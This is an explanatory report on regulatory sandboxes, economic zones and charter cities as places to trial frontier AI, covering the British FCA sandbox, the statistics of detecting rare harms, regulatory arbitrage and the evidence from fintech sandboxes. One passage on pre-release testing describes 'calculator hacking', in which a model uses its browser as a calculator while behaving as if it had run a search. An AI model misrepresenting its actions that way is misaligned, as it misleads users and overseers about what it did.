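# Regulatory sandboxes and special economic zones as testing grounds for frontier AI

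## What are regulatory sandboxes, special economic zones and charter cities?

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a regulator lets selected firms test a product for a limited time under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. A special economic zone is an area inside a country where different tax, customs or business rules apply. A charter city is a new city or district with wide power to write its own laws and run its own courts or regulators. All three are carve-outs, meaning a government suspends or changes the ordinary rules for those inside and keeps them for everyone else.

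Sandboxes began in finance, and zones in trade and manufacturing. Governments have since opened sandboxes to artificial intelligence (AI), and some offer or propose zones for it. Most of the arguments about sandboxes and zones are older than the technology. The British financial sandbox, which other countries copied, shows how a sandbox trial works.

### One firm's passage through the British sandbox

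The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of Britain's financial firms, announced its sandbox in November 2015 and opened it to applications in June 2016. Firms need authorisation before carrying out a regulated financial activity, so a start-up must spend time and money getting authorised before it knows whether anyone wants its product. The FCA wanted to fix this problem. Its *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), a feasibility report for the Treasury, proposed a "safe space" where firms could test products on real customers without "immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences".

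Bud was one of the first firms in the FCA sandbox. The start-up's app shows users all their financial products on one screen and introduces them to new ones. Bud told its story in *Inside the FCA Sandbox*, published on the financial-technology news site Finextra. The founders, a group of friends, knew little about regulation and had begun talking to consultants when the sandbox opened. In their application, they described their idea, the problem they thought it would solve, and how they would measure whether it did. They also included a timeline to show that they were ready to test.

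The FCA judged applicants on five criteria. The product had to belong to financial services, differ from products already on sale and promise an identifiable benefit to consumers. The firm had to need a sandbox to test it and to have researched the rules and risks. According to the FCA's *Financial Conduct Authority unveils successful sandbox firms* (2016), 24 of the 69 applicants to the first group passed, but six of those were not yet ready to begin testing.

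Bud still needed authorisation after the FCA accepted it into the sandbox, but it got a case officer and a quicker route to a limited licence. The case officer pointed to the relevant rules but did not prescribe solutions. Bud still had to fill in the standard forms and pay for the application, a legal opinion and a security test. The FCA granted a "restricted authorisation" in late December 2016, four months after accepting the firm. Such a licence covers only the agreed test, and the firm has to meet only the requirements proportionate to it.

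Restricted authorisation is one of four forms of rule relief that the FCA devised, where relief means any waiver, exemption or promise not to enforce that a participant receives. The FCA can also give a firm individual guidance on how it interprets a rule, and it will not act against the firm for following that guidance. It can waive or modify one of its own rules, but only if compliance would be unduly burdensome or would not serve the rule's purpose, and the waiver would not harm the FCA's objectives. Finally, it can send a "no enforcement action letter", which promises not to discipline the firm for the test. The letter binds only the FCA, so customers can still sue.

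The FCA's *Default standards for sandbox testing parameters* suggests tests of three to six months with a strict limit on size. The number of customers should be large enough to yield statistically relevant data and small enough to contain the risk. Ordinary retail customers keep their right to complain to an ombudsman and to claim from the national compensation scheme if the firm fails; only sophisticated customers may agree to limit their claims. The firm writes these terms into a testing plan (more generally called a sandbox plan), along with milestones, measures of success, a risk assessment and an exit strategy.

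The FCA matches safeguards to the risk of each test. Nextday Property, in the same sandbox cohort as Bud, promised an interest-free loan to customers whose homes it failed to sell within 90 days. For tests of this kind, the FCA required firms to hold more capital than the legal minimum so that they could honour their promises (*Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report*, FCA, 2017). In a trial of fully automated financial advice, customers received their report immediately but were told not to act on it until a second message confirmed that a qualified adviser had checked it. The case officer monitors each test throughout, and the FCA can stop it.

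The consultancy Deloitte and the trade body Innovate Finance interviewed participants for Deloitte's *A journey through the FCA regulatory sandbox* (2018) and found that firms could largely choose their own performance indicators. These normally tracked business aims, such as how many customers took up the product, rather than whether the firm met regulatory requirements. A company can learn a good deal about demand from such a trial, but the regulator may learn little about harm.

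At the end, the firm submits a final report. The British procedure does not require an exit report, which is the regulator's own written account of the results. A firm that wants to continue applies for a "variation of permission", which lifts the restrictions on its licence. Others drop the regulated part of the business or give up. Several of Deloitte's interviewees found this the least clear stage. One blockchain company had submitted its report but was still dealing with its sandbox case officer, with no sign of a transfer to the FCA's normal supervisors.

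Bud took part in two rounds and later gained licences to read customers' bank-account data and to start payments for them, as Finextra's *Bud gains Asip and Pisp licences* reported. Bud told Deloitte that "without the FCA regulatory sandbox we wouldn't have been successful". That is decent evidence that the programme helped Bud, but a participant's praise cannot show whether it taught the FCA anything or made any consumer safer.

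The procedure has changed little since then, though firms have been able to apply year-round since 2021. The FCA's *Apply to the Regulatory Sandbox* lists an initial screening of two to three weeks, a full assessment of eight to twelve weeks, and about six months of testing.

### Four programmes under one name

The FCA warns applicants on its current *Regulatory Sandbox* page that the programme "is not regulatory exempt". The tool it used most in the first year was restricted authorisation, which reduces the entry requirements to suit the size of the test, but the law still applies. At least four different things are called sandboxes, and some programmes with that name relax more rules than the FCA's does, while others relax none.

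Some sandboxes offer only advice. A firm describes its product, and officials explain which rules apply. The FCA does this through Innovation Pathways, a service for firms not yet ready to test. Its "informal steers" carry little legal weight, so firms follow them at their own risk.

Others offer supervised technical testing, in which a regulator or outside expert watches a product work under agreed conditions, with no change to the law. The FCA's AI Live Testing serves firms whose AI products are close to deployment, according to Mortgage Soup's *FCA opens AI sandbox with NVIDIA to accelerate innovation in financial services*. The third kind gives relief from rules, through waivers or promises not to enforce them, and is the only one of the four that is strictly a carve-out.

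The fourth kind supplies data, and sometimes computing power. According to Finextra's *FCA implements permanent Digital Sandbox*, the platform gives developers more than 200 synthetic, public or anonymised data sets for testing prototypes. Developers need few exemptions from the rules because no customers are exposed. A newer "Supercharged Sandbox" adds computing power from the chipmaker NVIDIA. The FCA has admitted 21 organisations to its second group to test their own products, with support from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models.

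One programme can combine several of these. The differences still matter when judging what "sandboxes" achieve, because the success of a data platform is not evidence that waiving a safety rule is wise.

### A place instead of a firm

Special economic zones and charter cities have different rules that apply within a defined area. While a sandbox regulator selects each firm, reviews its plan and sets an end date, a zone is open to any business that locates there and meets the general conditions. Zones usually have no closing date, although particular tax breaks may expire. A manufacturer in a typical zone imports parts duty-free, pays less tax and gets its permits from a single office. Most of the country's other laws, including its criminal law, still apply.

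A charter city replaces much more of that law. The economist Paul Romer popularised the idea in 2009. He proposed building new cities on empty land, with charters that would set better rules than the host country could manage elsewhere. People would choose to move in, and the city's growth or failure would show whether the rules worked. Próspera, on the Honduran island of Roatán, is the best-known attempt.

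Zones and cities can therefore show how a whole body of law performs over years, with real firms and residents living under it, which no six-month test could do. They are poorly suited to other kinds of learning. A business in a zone normally has no testing plan, case officer or cap on customers, and it need not report what went wrong. Its customers may all live outside the zone. The FCA both gathers the experience and writes the rules, but where a charter city has its own regulator, different officials write the national rules, so someone has to pass the lessons on to them.

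### How many there are

Sandboxes spread quickly after 2016. The World Bank's *Global Experiences from Regulatory Sandboxes* (2020) counted 73 fintech sandboxes in 57 jurisdictions in November 2020. According to an accompanying brief (World Bank, 2020), this total included sandboxes that governments had announced as well as those in operation, and roughly three-quarters dated from the start of 2018 to mid-2020.

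The Datasphere Initiative, a think tank, published the most recent count of AI sandboxes in *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026). It found 90 in 39 countries, out of 263 sandboxes of all kinds. Of the 90, 72 are national, 11 are local and seven span several countries. It had counted 31 a year earlier, though part of the rise may come from a fuller search.

The figure of 90 covers sandboxes "about" AI, such as those that the European Union's AI Act requires of member states, and sandboxes "including" AI, where AI is one technology among several. For example, it includes Japan's national sandbox, which also takes blockchain and robotics projects in fields from farming to energy. The total also covers both "operational" and regulatory sandboxes, which the Datasphere Initiative classifies by the main purpose of the test environment. The number that waive any rule for an AI product is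 presumably much smaller.

Firms were testing AI in financial sandboxes well before anyone built separate ones for it. The FCA's *10 Year Anniversary* lists 370 AI applications across all the regulator's innovation services, of which the FCA accepted 48 per cent. The early ones were for narrow tools, such as software that matched borrowers to mortgages or flagged suspicious payments.

### Frontier AI, models and systems

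Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the systems built on them. This year's frontier models will be ordinary before long, so lawmakers have to update any law that defines them by a fixed threshold of size or computing power. The models' generality also causes problems for sandboxes. Bud's app did one job, so the FCA could list in advance most of the ways it might go wrong. That list is harder to write for a frontier model, which writes software, answers medical questions and runs other programs on a user's behalf, and whose developer learns of some of its abilities only after training.

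An AI model is a trained network, a very large set of numbers that turns an input into an output. An AI system is the product someone builds around a model, with an interface, standing instructions, filters, and perhaps access to data or other software. A bank that offers customers an AI adviser has usually built its system on another company's model, and thousands of other systems may run on that model. Many laws place different duties on the makers of models and the makers of systems.

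A trial can restrict an AI system without restricting the model it is built on. A regulator can limit the bank's adviser to 500 customers and require a person to check every answer, much as the FCA did with automated advice. Those limits don't stop other businesses with access to the model from using it. For the model itself, the closest equivalent to a supervised trial is pre-deployment testing, in which a government body or outside evaluator examines it before release.

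### Two expectations

People who favour carve-outs and people who distrust them expect different things to happen inside.

Supporters argue that a rule written before anyone has used a new product is partly guesswork. It may forbid something harmless and miss the real danger, and rules are hard to withdraw. But if regulators wait, the harm may appear only when millions of people depend on the product. A small trial lets officials watch the product while few people are exposed, stop the trial if necessary, and require safeguards before the mass launch. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2022), an American free-market think tank, argues that regulators who see how different rules affect businesses can write better ones. What a regulator finds out from a trial and then uses to change rules, guidance or supervision is called regulatory learning. Some of it is unplanned. In the first year of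 its sandbox, the FCA saw first-hand that banks were refusing accounts to whole classes of sandbox firms, which it had not designed any test to find out.

Critics argue that a safety rule usually exists because the firm would not otherwise pay for the damage it does, so lifting the rule shifts that cost back to customers or strangers. The firms keenest to enter are likely to be those that would gain most from looser rules. Officials need willing participants, which gives them a motive to be lenient, and confidentiality keeps outsiders from checking the results. Governments also compete for investment, and a country that hosts a lightly regulated company gets the jobs and taxes while some of the risk falls on other countries. This allows regulatory arbitrage, in which a company chooses a place, legal form or programme because its rules are looser, while the risks fall partly on people elsewhere.

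In 2015 the FCA considered exempting sandbox firms from authorisation altogether. It noted that its regular powers would not apply to these firms, that their customers would lose the compensation scheme's protection, and that some firms might use the exemption to shelter unauthorised business. It dropped the idea, though the reason it gave was that European law left almost nothing it could exempt.

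Bud used the same fear to argue for sandboxes. In a Finextra article, it complained that companies frustrated by regulation, especially in taxis and hotels, had already turned to arbitrage, and it presented the sandbox as a way to bring such firms back within a regulator's reach. Much of the disagreement arises because critics compare a carve-out with full enforcement of the existing rules, while supporters compare it with what they think firms will do without one, which is to launch anyway or go somewhere else.

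## What can a limited trial teach about safety, and when is an exemption arbitrage?

Supporters of exemptions expect a small trial to reveal dangers before a mass launch. How well it can do this depends mainly on how rare the dangers are.

### Ten thousand uses without harm

Suppose 10,000 people each use an AI adviser once in a sandbox and none of them comes to harm. Write p for the chance that a single use causes harm, and n for the number of uses. If the uses are independent, the chance of getting through all of them without harm is (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of p that would produce a clean run only 5 per cent of the time:

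(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n, a result known as the "rule of three". If the true rate of harm were above 3/n, a clean run would happen less than one time in twenty.

The rule comes from medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to use it when reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Regulatory guidance on medicines prescribes the same rule when a suspected side effect never appears in a drug trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

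With 10,000 clean uses, the bound is 3 in 10,000. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates a language model's expected number of failures by multiplying its failure rate by the expected number of uses. ChatGPT has 1.2 billion users, according to OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026). If each of them used a product once and it caused harm at the bound, 360,000 people would be harmed. The true number might be zero, but a clean trial of this size cannot rule out 360,000. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about 3 million clean uses, and even that rate would mean 1,200 harms in 1.2 billion uses.

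Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, turned the question round and calculated how often a product with a real flaw would pass a test without a single failure:

| True rate of harm | 520 uses | 10,000 uses | 100,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 36.8% | under 0.1% |
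| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

These figures are too optimistic for most real trials, because they depend on uses being independent. A sandbox is more likely to have 400 customers who ask 25 questions each, and one customer's questions tend to be alike. Kaur gives the standard correction, which divides the number of uses by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of uses in each cluster and ρ (rho) measures how strongly outcomes within a cluster are correlated. If ρ is only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 10,000 questions are equivalent to roughly 2,900 independent ones and the bound rises to about 1 in 1,000.

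The calculation also assumes that someone notices every harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone reading a report of zero harms to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked, how many people they followed and for how long. If a firm's monitors catch only half the harms, the bound doubles to 1 in 1,667. A six-month trial will miss the harm from a pension recommendation that turns out badly after ten years.

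A test is also weaker if the developer keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, because a bound calculated for a fixed number of tests no longer holds. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks. The bound applies to the chance that the next output will contain a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. Developers can fix the failures they know about, so the decision to stop testing should depend on the risk of unseen kinds.

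Some methods get more out of the same number of tests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each test question would draw a dangerous answer. This probability can be slightly above zero even for a question the model nearly always refuses. The highest probabilities grow in a regular way as the number of questions increases, so the researchers could extend the trend from 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000. For misuse, 86 per cent of their forecasts came within a factor of ten. That is still a wide margin for a safety decision, and the method assumes that later questions come from the same population as the test questions.

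Experts who try to break a product can also learn more than customers who use it. Kaur imagines an expert attack that succeeds against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. If the attack fails, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. It would take about 4,400 ordinary prompts, all without harm, to raise by the same factor the odds that a model's harm rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. Kaur invented the two percentages for illustration, and developers rarely publish real ones.

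Neither method requires a government to waive any rules. The case for relaxing a rule to learn about rare and severe harms is therefore weak, because a small live trial will probably not reveal any and there are better ways to study them.

### What small trials find well

A limited trial is better at revealing frequent errors than rare ones. A fault that affects 1 use in 100 has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 299 uses.

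Live use can also reveal faults that laboratory tests underestimate. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with older OpenAI models and had an unreleased model write the next reply. This usually predicted the rate of misbehaviour after release to within a factor of two to five. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2, largely because the simulated set-up did not match the real product. At the real rate, a live trial of 10,000 conversations would have had about a 97 per cent chance of containing at least one case. Neither approach helps much with very rare failures. As Williams and colleagues point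 out, a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of 1 million.

A regulator can discover that a rule is unclear without a large sample. If one competent firm cannot tell whether its chatbot is giving regulated advice, the rule has a gap, and the regulator can fix it for everyone. The FCA likewise did not need a large sample to discover that banks were refusing accounts to firms in its sandbox.

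Small trials are also good for checking a firm's monitoring. An official can plant 50 known errors in a test and count how many the firm reports. A firm that reports only 20 is not ready to serve a million customers, even if it has a clean record.

### Conditions for learning from a trial

A trial's results can't be interpreted without a comparison group. An AI adviser that makes 40 unsuitable recommendations in 10,000 is safer than human advisers if they make 60. Sandbox firms also tend to launch a new product under a relaxed rule, so officials cannot tell whether the product or the rule change caused the result. To learn about the rule, they would have to offer the same product to similar customers and randomly choose which of them kept the rule's protection. Kaur calculates that such a test needs about 3,700 uses in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall in harm from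 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Detecting a halving from 0.1 per cent takes about ten times as many.

The participants also have to resemble the firms that the eventual rule will cover. Firms volunteer for sandboxes, regulators choose the ones they prefer, and a case officer watches them closely. The average firm under a general rule gets none of that attention. The legal scholar Hilary Allen has criticised fintech sandboxes partly for their skewed samples, and Chinese officials have tended to hold policy trials in favoured places. The customers and their requests have to be typical too. Kaur compared two well-known collections of hostile test prompts with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. Finding no harm in one population doesn't put an upper limit on the harm in another unless there is reason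 to think the two are alike.

Finally, the results must reach the people who write the rules, which is harder in a zone with its own authorities than in a sandbox like the FCA's. A confidential report is of little use to a legislature. It helps if officials write down before the trial which results would lead them to keep, change or drop the rule, since otherwise they can read almost any outcome as a success. The legal scholar Ruschemeier (2025) argues in *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes* that only a serious attempt to improve regulation can justify what sandboxes cost the public.

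### When an exemption is arbitrage

A firm may want an exemption even if no one learns from it. The comparison below is a simple way to separate exemptions worth granting from those that only move risk. It doesn't come from a published source, and its figures are made up.

Firm's gain = compliance cost saved + liability avoided − cost of moving

Society's gain = compliance cost saved + value of what is learned − added harm

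Arbitrage is the case where the firm gains and society loses. "Society" includes people in other countries. Avoided liability does not appear in society's sum, because whatever the firm saves in compensation the injured person loses. The cost of moving is a cost to society too, strictly speaking, but subtracting it would not change the verdict in either of these cases:

| | Mortgage adviser in a sandbox | Voice-cloning firm in a zone |
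|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost saved | £300,000 | £2,000,000 |
| Liability avoided | £50,000 | £5,000,000 |
| Cost of moving | £150,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Firm's gain | £200,000 | £6,000,000 |
| Value of what is learned | £500,000 | £100,000 |
| Added harm | £350,000 | £8,000,000 |
| Society's gain | £450,000 | −£5,900,000 |

In the sandbox, the regulator excuses an AI mortgage adviser from having a qualified person sign off every recommendation. The "cost of moving" is the cost of applying and reporting. Some customers get worse advice, but the regulator learns that checking one recommendation in ten catches nearly all the errors, and it relaxes the rule for every lender. If it had not used the results, the value of learning would have been zero, society would have lost £50,000, and the same exemption would have been arbitrage.

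The second firm sells software that imitates people's voices. It moves to a zone where it need not verify its customers and where fraud victims abroad cannot easily sue. The zone's officials collect almost no data. The exemption would be worthwhile only if they learned something worth more than £6 million. The value of what a trial teaches is the hardest number in the comparison to estimate, so it is useful to work out how valuable the lesson would have to be and then consider whether a trial of that size could teach it.

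If the voice-cloning firm had to compensate everyone it harmed, it would stay where it was, because moving would save it £2 million but cost it £8 million in damages and £1 million in moving expenses. By this reckoning, when a firm pays for all the harm it adds, an exemption that profits the firm cannot leave society worse off. In practice, the firm may go bankrupt before it pays, or the victims may never find out who harmed them.

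Full liability would also keep out the mortgage firm, even though its trial is worth running, because other people get most of the benefit from what the regulator discovers. A government that wants such a trial could openly pay part of its cost without limiting customers' right to compensation.

### Competition between jurisdictions

The economic case for sandboxes is that developers and regulators lack information they need. A developer does not know what the regulator will accept, and the regulator cannot see how the product behaves. Good products may therefore stay off the market while bad ones reach it. Ruschemeier summarises an analysis by Antonella Zarra, who argues that well-designed sandboxes can help close these gaps. Zarra also draws on the Collingridge dilemma, the choice between regulating a technology before it is understood and regulating it after it has become hard to change.

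This argument depends on the regulator wanting the information, but a government competing for investment may care more about attracting the firm. Suppose nine-tenths of the harm from the voice-cloning software falls abroad. The host country then bears only £800,000 of it, and if the firm's savings stay in the country, the host gains a net £1.3 million, before counting jobs and taxes. Its neighbours lose firms and may loosen their own rules in response. This is usually called a race to the bottom. Each government acts sensibly given its own costs and benefits, but together they end up with weaker protection than any of them would have chosen alone.

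Defenders of regulatory competition reply that it also removes rules that were never worth having. If a licence costs firms £2 million and prevents £200,000 of harm, the first country to abolish it attracts business, others follow, and nearly everyone gains. Officials who face no competition have less reason to find and remove such rules.

American lawyers had this argument about company law in the 1970s. William Cary, a former head of the country's securities regulator, accused Delaware of attracting companies by favouring managers over shareholders. Ralph Winter, a law professor, answered that investors would pay less for shares in companies with bad rules, which would give managers a reason to avoid them. Winter's answer depends on the person at risk being able to see the risk and charge for it, as shareholders sometimes can. A pensioner who loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned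 voice has no dealings with the company that made the software, and no say in where it settled. Competition between jurisdictions therefore deserves much less trust when the harm falls on strangers than when it falls on informed customers.

### Five facts to look for in any carve-out

1. **Who takes part.** The number of firms matters, and so do their size and how officials chose them. Rivals outside still pay the full cost of the rule, which is why Ruschemeier treats equal treatment as a legal problem for sandboxes and would bar the major technology companies from them.

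2. **Which rule officials relax.** Excusing a firm from a form or a fee is a small matter beside excusing it from a safety check or from liability, and many programmes relax nothing.

3. **Who bears the harm.** Customers who agreed to a test and can claim compensation are in a different position from people who never heard of it. A limit on the number of customers protects the second group only if the harm stays with the customers.

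4. **What the regulator measures and publishes.** A failure count means little without the number of uses and a definition of failure. *Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* compared two models under several definitions: one of them, GPT-OSS, produced gibberish in 6.1 per cent of its answers, while the other, Gemma, almost never did but failed to refuse in 14.1 per cent. Which looks worse depends on what counts as a failure. In nine public documents on leading AI models, Kaur found only one harm rate with both an exact number of failures and an exact number of tests.

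5. **Whether a general rule changed.** Armando Guio Español and Pascal Koenig, whose study Ruschemeier also summarises, found that evaluators have judged sandboxes mainly by innovation and access to markets. Evidence of regulatory learning would be a rule, a piece of guidance or a supervisory practice that officials altered for firms outside the programme because of what happened inside. A published decision to keep the old rule because the trial went badly is just as good.

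## What did fintech sandboxes do for firms, consumers and regulators?

Financial regulators have run sandboxes for about ten years, long enough for researchers to check what happened to the firms that took part. Most of the research is about the money firms raised, because investment deals leave public records and harm to customers often does not.

### Did sandbox firms raise more money?

Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2024), in *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding*, found from British data for 2014 to 2019 that firms raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering the FCA's sandbox and that their chance of raising capital rose by 50 per cent. Entry also improved firms' survival and increased their patenting.

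Simply comparing sandbox firms with other start-ups would prove little, since the FCA turned most applicants away and presumably kept the better ones. *Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (2020), an earlier version of the study, describes two ways of dealing with this. The FCA admitted firms in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019, so the first method compares firms that had just entered with firms that were accepted later and met the same entry criteria. It covers 56 of the 118 firms admitted, leaving out large companies, such as HSBC, and firms with missing data. The second method matches 54 of these with 158 start-ups of similar age, industry and location that never entered. The two methods gave almost identical estimates, 15.0 and 15.1 per cent.

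The 50 per cent rise is large, but it starts from a small base. In an average quarter, 6.1 per cent of the firms raised money, and entering the sandbox added 3.1 percentage points. If quarters are independent, a firm's chance of raising money within a year rises from about 22 to 32 per cent.

The 15 per cent figure is less reliable. Firms raise nothing in most quarters, and zero has no logarithm, so the researchers added one to every amount before taking logs. This makes the result depend on the unit of money. Suppose a deal of $4.7 million, the average in their data, becomes 3.1 percentage points more likely. The average logarithm rises by 0.05 if amounts are in millions of dollars, which economists would normally read as 5 per cent, but by 0.48 if they are in dollars. The direction of the effect is more certain, because the researchers also found an increase using methods designed for data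 with many zeros.

Funding rose in the first quarter after entry, before a six-month test could have finished, so investors were reacting to the FCA's decision to admit the firm rather than to anything the test had shown. The effect faded after about two years. The gain was larger for small and young firms, about which investors know least, and entry brought in more first-time and foreign investors. Firms whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed less advice from a case officer.

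### Selection or treatment?

*The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry* (Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan, 2022) found less evidence that the sandbox changed the firms in it. The study compared each sandbox firm with a fast-growing start-up from the same industry and founding year. Sandbox firms were bigger, averaging 22 employees against 11, and were 4.6 percentage points more likely to raise money in a given quarter. But their fundraising did not improve after they entered. They raised money in 19.6 per cent of quarters before entry and 16.2 per cent afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance.

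Firms in the FCA's sandbox may outperform those outside it because the FCA picks firms that would have done well anyway (selection) or because the sandbox itself helps them (treatment). Under selection alone, the gap would exist before entry and continue afterwards, while treatment should widen it after entry. Hellmann and colleagues found that the gap did not widen, while Cornelli and colleagues found that firms improved on entry.

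Selection can't explain the whole disagreement, because Hellmann and colleagues also compared early entrants with later ones and still found no improvement. The two teams also used different databases, samples of firms and statistical models. Hellmann and colleagues point out that the other team's model let the effect of entry vary with a firm's age, its location and the sex of its chief executive. Depending on how researchers code these traits, the main result can describe one type of firm instead of the average firm.

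The second study is also too small to contradict the first. Its funding comparison includes only 38 sandbox firms. Its main estimate is that entry lowered the chance of raising money by 1.4 percentage points a quarter, but the published statistics imply a 95 per cent range from roughly −8 to +6 points. The 3.1-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues reported is well within that range.

Even with staggered groups, Cornelli and colleagues' estimate may partly reflect firms' readiness for investment rather than the effect of the sandbox. The FCA wanted firms that were ready to test, and such firms are probably looking for investors as well. The study found no unusual rise in funding before entry, which is reassuring, but a firm may become ready for investors and for the sandbox in the same month. Taking the two studies together, the FCA most likely chose better firms and gave them some help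 for a year or two.

Firms outside the sandbox may also have gained. When a firm entered, more start-ups formed in its industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised money after a year. Hellmann and colleagues suggest that newcomers copy solutions the regulator has already accepted. For example, Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform agreed with the FCA that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes. Later platforms could expect the FCA to accept the same arrangement.

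*The Sandbox Paradox*, a paper on regulatory privilege, complains that sandboxes favour the chosen firms over their competitors. If that were the main effect, other firms in the industry should have lost ground. There is some evidence that they gained instead, but it is thin. Only a few of the quarters that the researchers checked show a significant rise, and the FCA may have favoured industries that were about to grow anyway.

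None of this shows that the public gained, since a start-up with a harmful product can also raise money. Cornelli and colleagues caution that their results do not establish that sandboxes are "unambiguously welfare-enhancing", because sandboxes cost public money to run and because consumer welfare and financial stability are separate goals.

### Customers of Canadian crypto platforms

In 2017 the FCA reviewed its own record on consumer protection and was satisfied, partly because it had worked with firms to design safeguards for each test. The legal scholar Hilary Allen, in *Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), points out that little independent evidence has appeared since. Safeguards benefit customers only if they prevent losses, and the FCA's work in designing them does not show that they did.

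The most direct evidence on customers comes from Canada. Many people there buy cryptocurrency through online platforms that also hold it for them, so they can lose everything if the managers are dishonest or careless. This danger became clear to customers when QuadrigaCX, a Canadian platform, collapsed in 2019, and again when the much larger FTX collapsed in 2022. Canada's securities regulators brought platforms into sandboxes and wrote special terms for each one. Sarro's *Sandbox Fictions* concludes that the regulators reduced this danger, the most serious that the platforms posed.

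That is a real gain in safety, and neither of the British funding studies measured anything like it. But the regulators handled other risks much less well. Sarro found that they tended to act only when a risk resembled one they knew from ordinary securities trading, or after it had hurt enough customers to draw public attention. Theft and poor safekeeping were familiar problems because stockbrokers have long held assets for their clients. The argument for sandboxes is that they help officials spot unfamiliar risks early, which these regulators mostly failed to do.

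The trial also never quite ended. When Sarro wrote, 19 platforms were operating under individual waivers long after they had nominally left the sandbox. The terms sometimes differed between platforms with no public explanation, and regulators did not always enforce them. In 2023 and 2024, regulators tolerated trading in stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies designed to hold a steady price, although their own public statements suggested that the waivers did not allow it. Customers could hardly know which protections applied, and new competitors could not simply read the rules and comply.

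Waivers like these may still protect customers better than no supervision. But the regulators had the legal power to shut the platforms down, and Sarro thinks they may have held back partly to look friendly to innovation. Sarro wants sandbox designers to ask when a regulator must replace individual waivers with a general rule, and how it will monitor a product after the firm leaves. Sarro also thinks a sandbox should have the same goals as the rest of regulation, so that promoting innovation and protecting consumers are not left to separate offices.

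### What regulators paid for their lessons

In 2019 the office of the UN Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance reported on early sandboxes and financial inclusion, meaning access to banking for people who lack it. They concluded, in a passage that Allen quotes, that sandboxes were "neither necessary nor sufficient" for financial inclusion. Regulators could settle most of the questions raised in sandbox tests without a live trial. An innovation office, which advises firms but relaxes no rules, could often do the same job at lower cost.

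Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed for that report had significantly underestimated the staff and money a sandbox would take. A case officer has to learn each product, negotiate its safeguards and monitor the test. The legal scholar Ross Buckley and colleagues think sandboxes became popular because they seemed to offer innovation without requiring so much staff and money. They warn that a regulator that does not provide the staff should not expect much innovation.

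The 2019 finding probably applies less well to AI. A lawyer can work out whether a payment firm needs a licence by reading its business plan, but a chatbot's documentation isn't enough to predict how it will answer a confused pensioner. Someone has to test the chatbot, though not necessarily on the public or under a waiver.

Testing one product in several countries at once proved harder still. In October 2020, the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of regulators, invited firms to apply for cross-border tests. Each firm had to meet the entry criteria of every country where it wanted to test. Of 38 applicants, nine got through the assessment and two reached live testing. The network has not run a second round.

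Requiring every regulator to agree is enough to explain much of this. If a firm had a hypothetical 60 per cent chance of satisfying each regulator, and the decisions were independent, its chance of satisfying all three would be about 22 per cent. AI developers that sell the same product in dozens of countries would also see their chances fall with each regulator they had to satisfy.

### Allen's objections and the replies

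Allen argues that regulators get a distorted view of the market from sandboxes because of who applies. Firms that designed their products to comply with the law have no reason to enter. Firms that insist the law does not cover them also stay away, though they may be the ones regulators most need to understand. Officials then choose among the remaining applicants, often without clear criteria.

The second part of the argument concerns regulatory capture, in which officials come to put an industry's interests ahead of the public's. Even without bribes, a case officer who hears about a technology mainly from the company selling it may gradually adopt the company's view, particularly if the officer lacks the technical knowledge to question it. Allen thinks a sandbox makes this worse because the regulator has chosen the firm and will look foolish if it fails. Officials who have become "cheerleaders"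 for the firms they chose may also be reluctant to share bad news with other regulators.

Supporters reply that the alternative is slow and often out of date. The legal scholar Wolf-Georg Ringe, whose case for AI sandboxes Allen quotes, gives the European Union's AI Act as an example. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators would find it very hard to overhaul once it had passed. Officials can adjust a sandbox much more quickly. Ringe also expects a controlled trial to uncover risks before a product spreads, and cooperation between firms and regulators to build trust. *How regulatory sandboxes help fintechs raise funding*, a VoxEU article by the researchers who produced the 15 per cent estimate, similarly suggests that sandboxes could give regulators time to understand how a new product affects people's welfare.

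A defender of sandboxes could add that ordinary supervision also gives regulators a skewed sample, since they hear mostly about firms that have failed or drawn complaints. Working closely with firms can also be useful, as when the FCA learned that banks were refusing them accounts.

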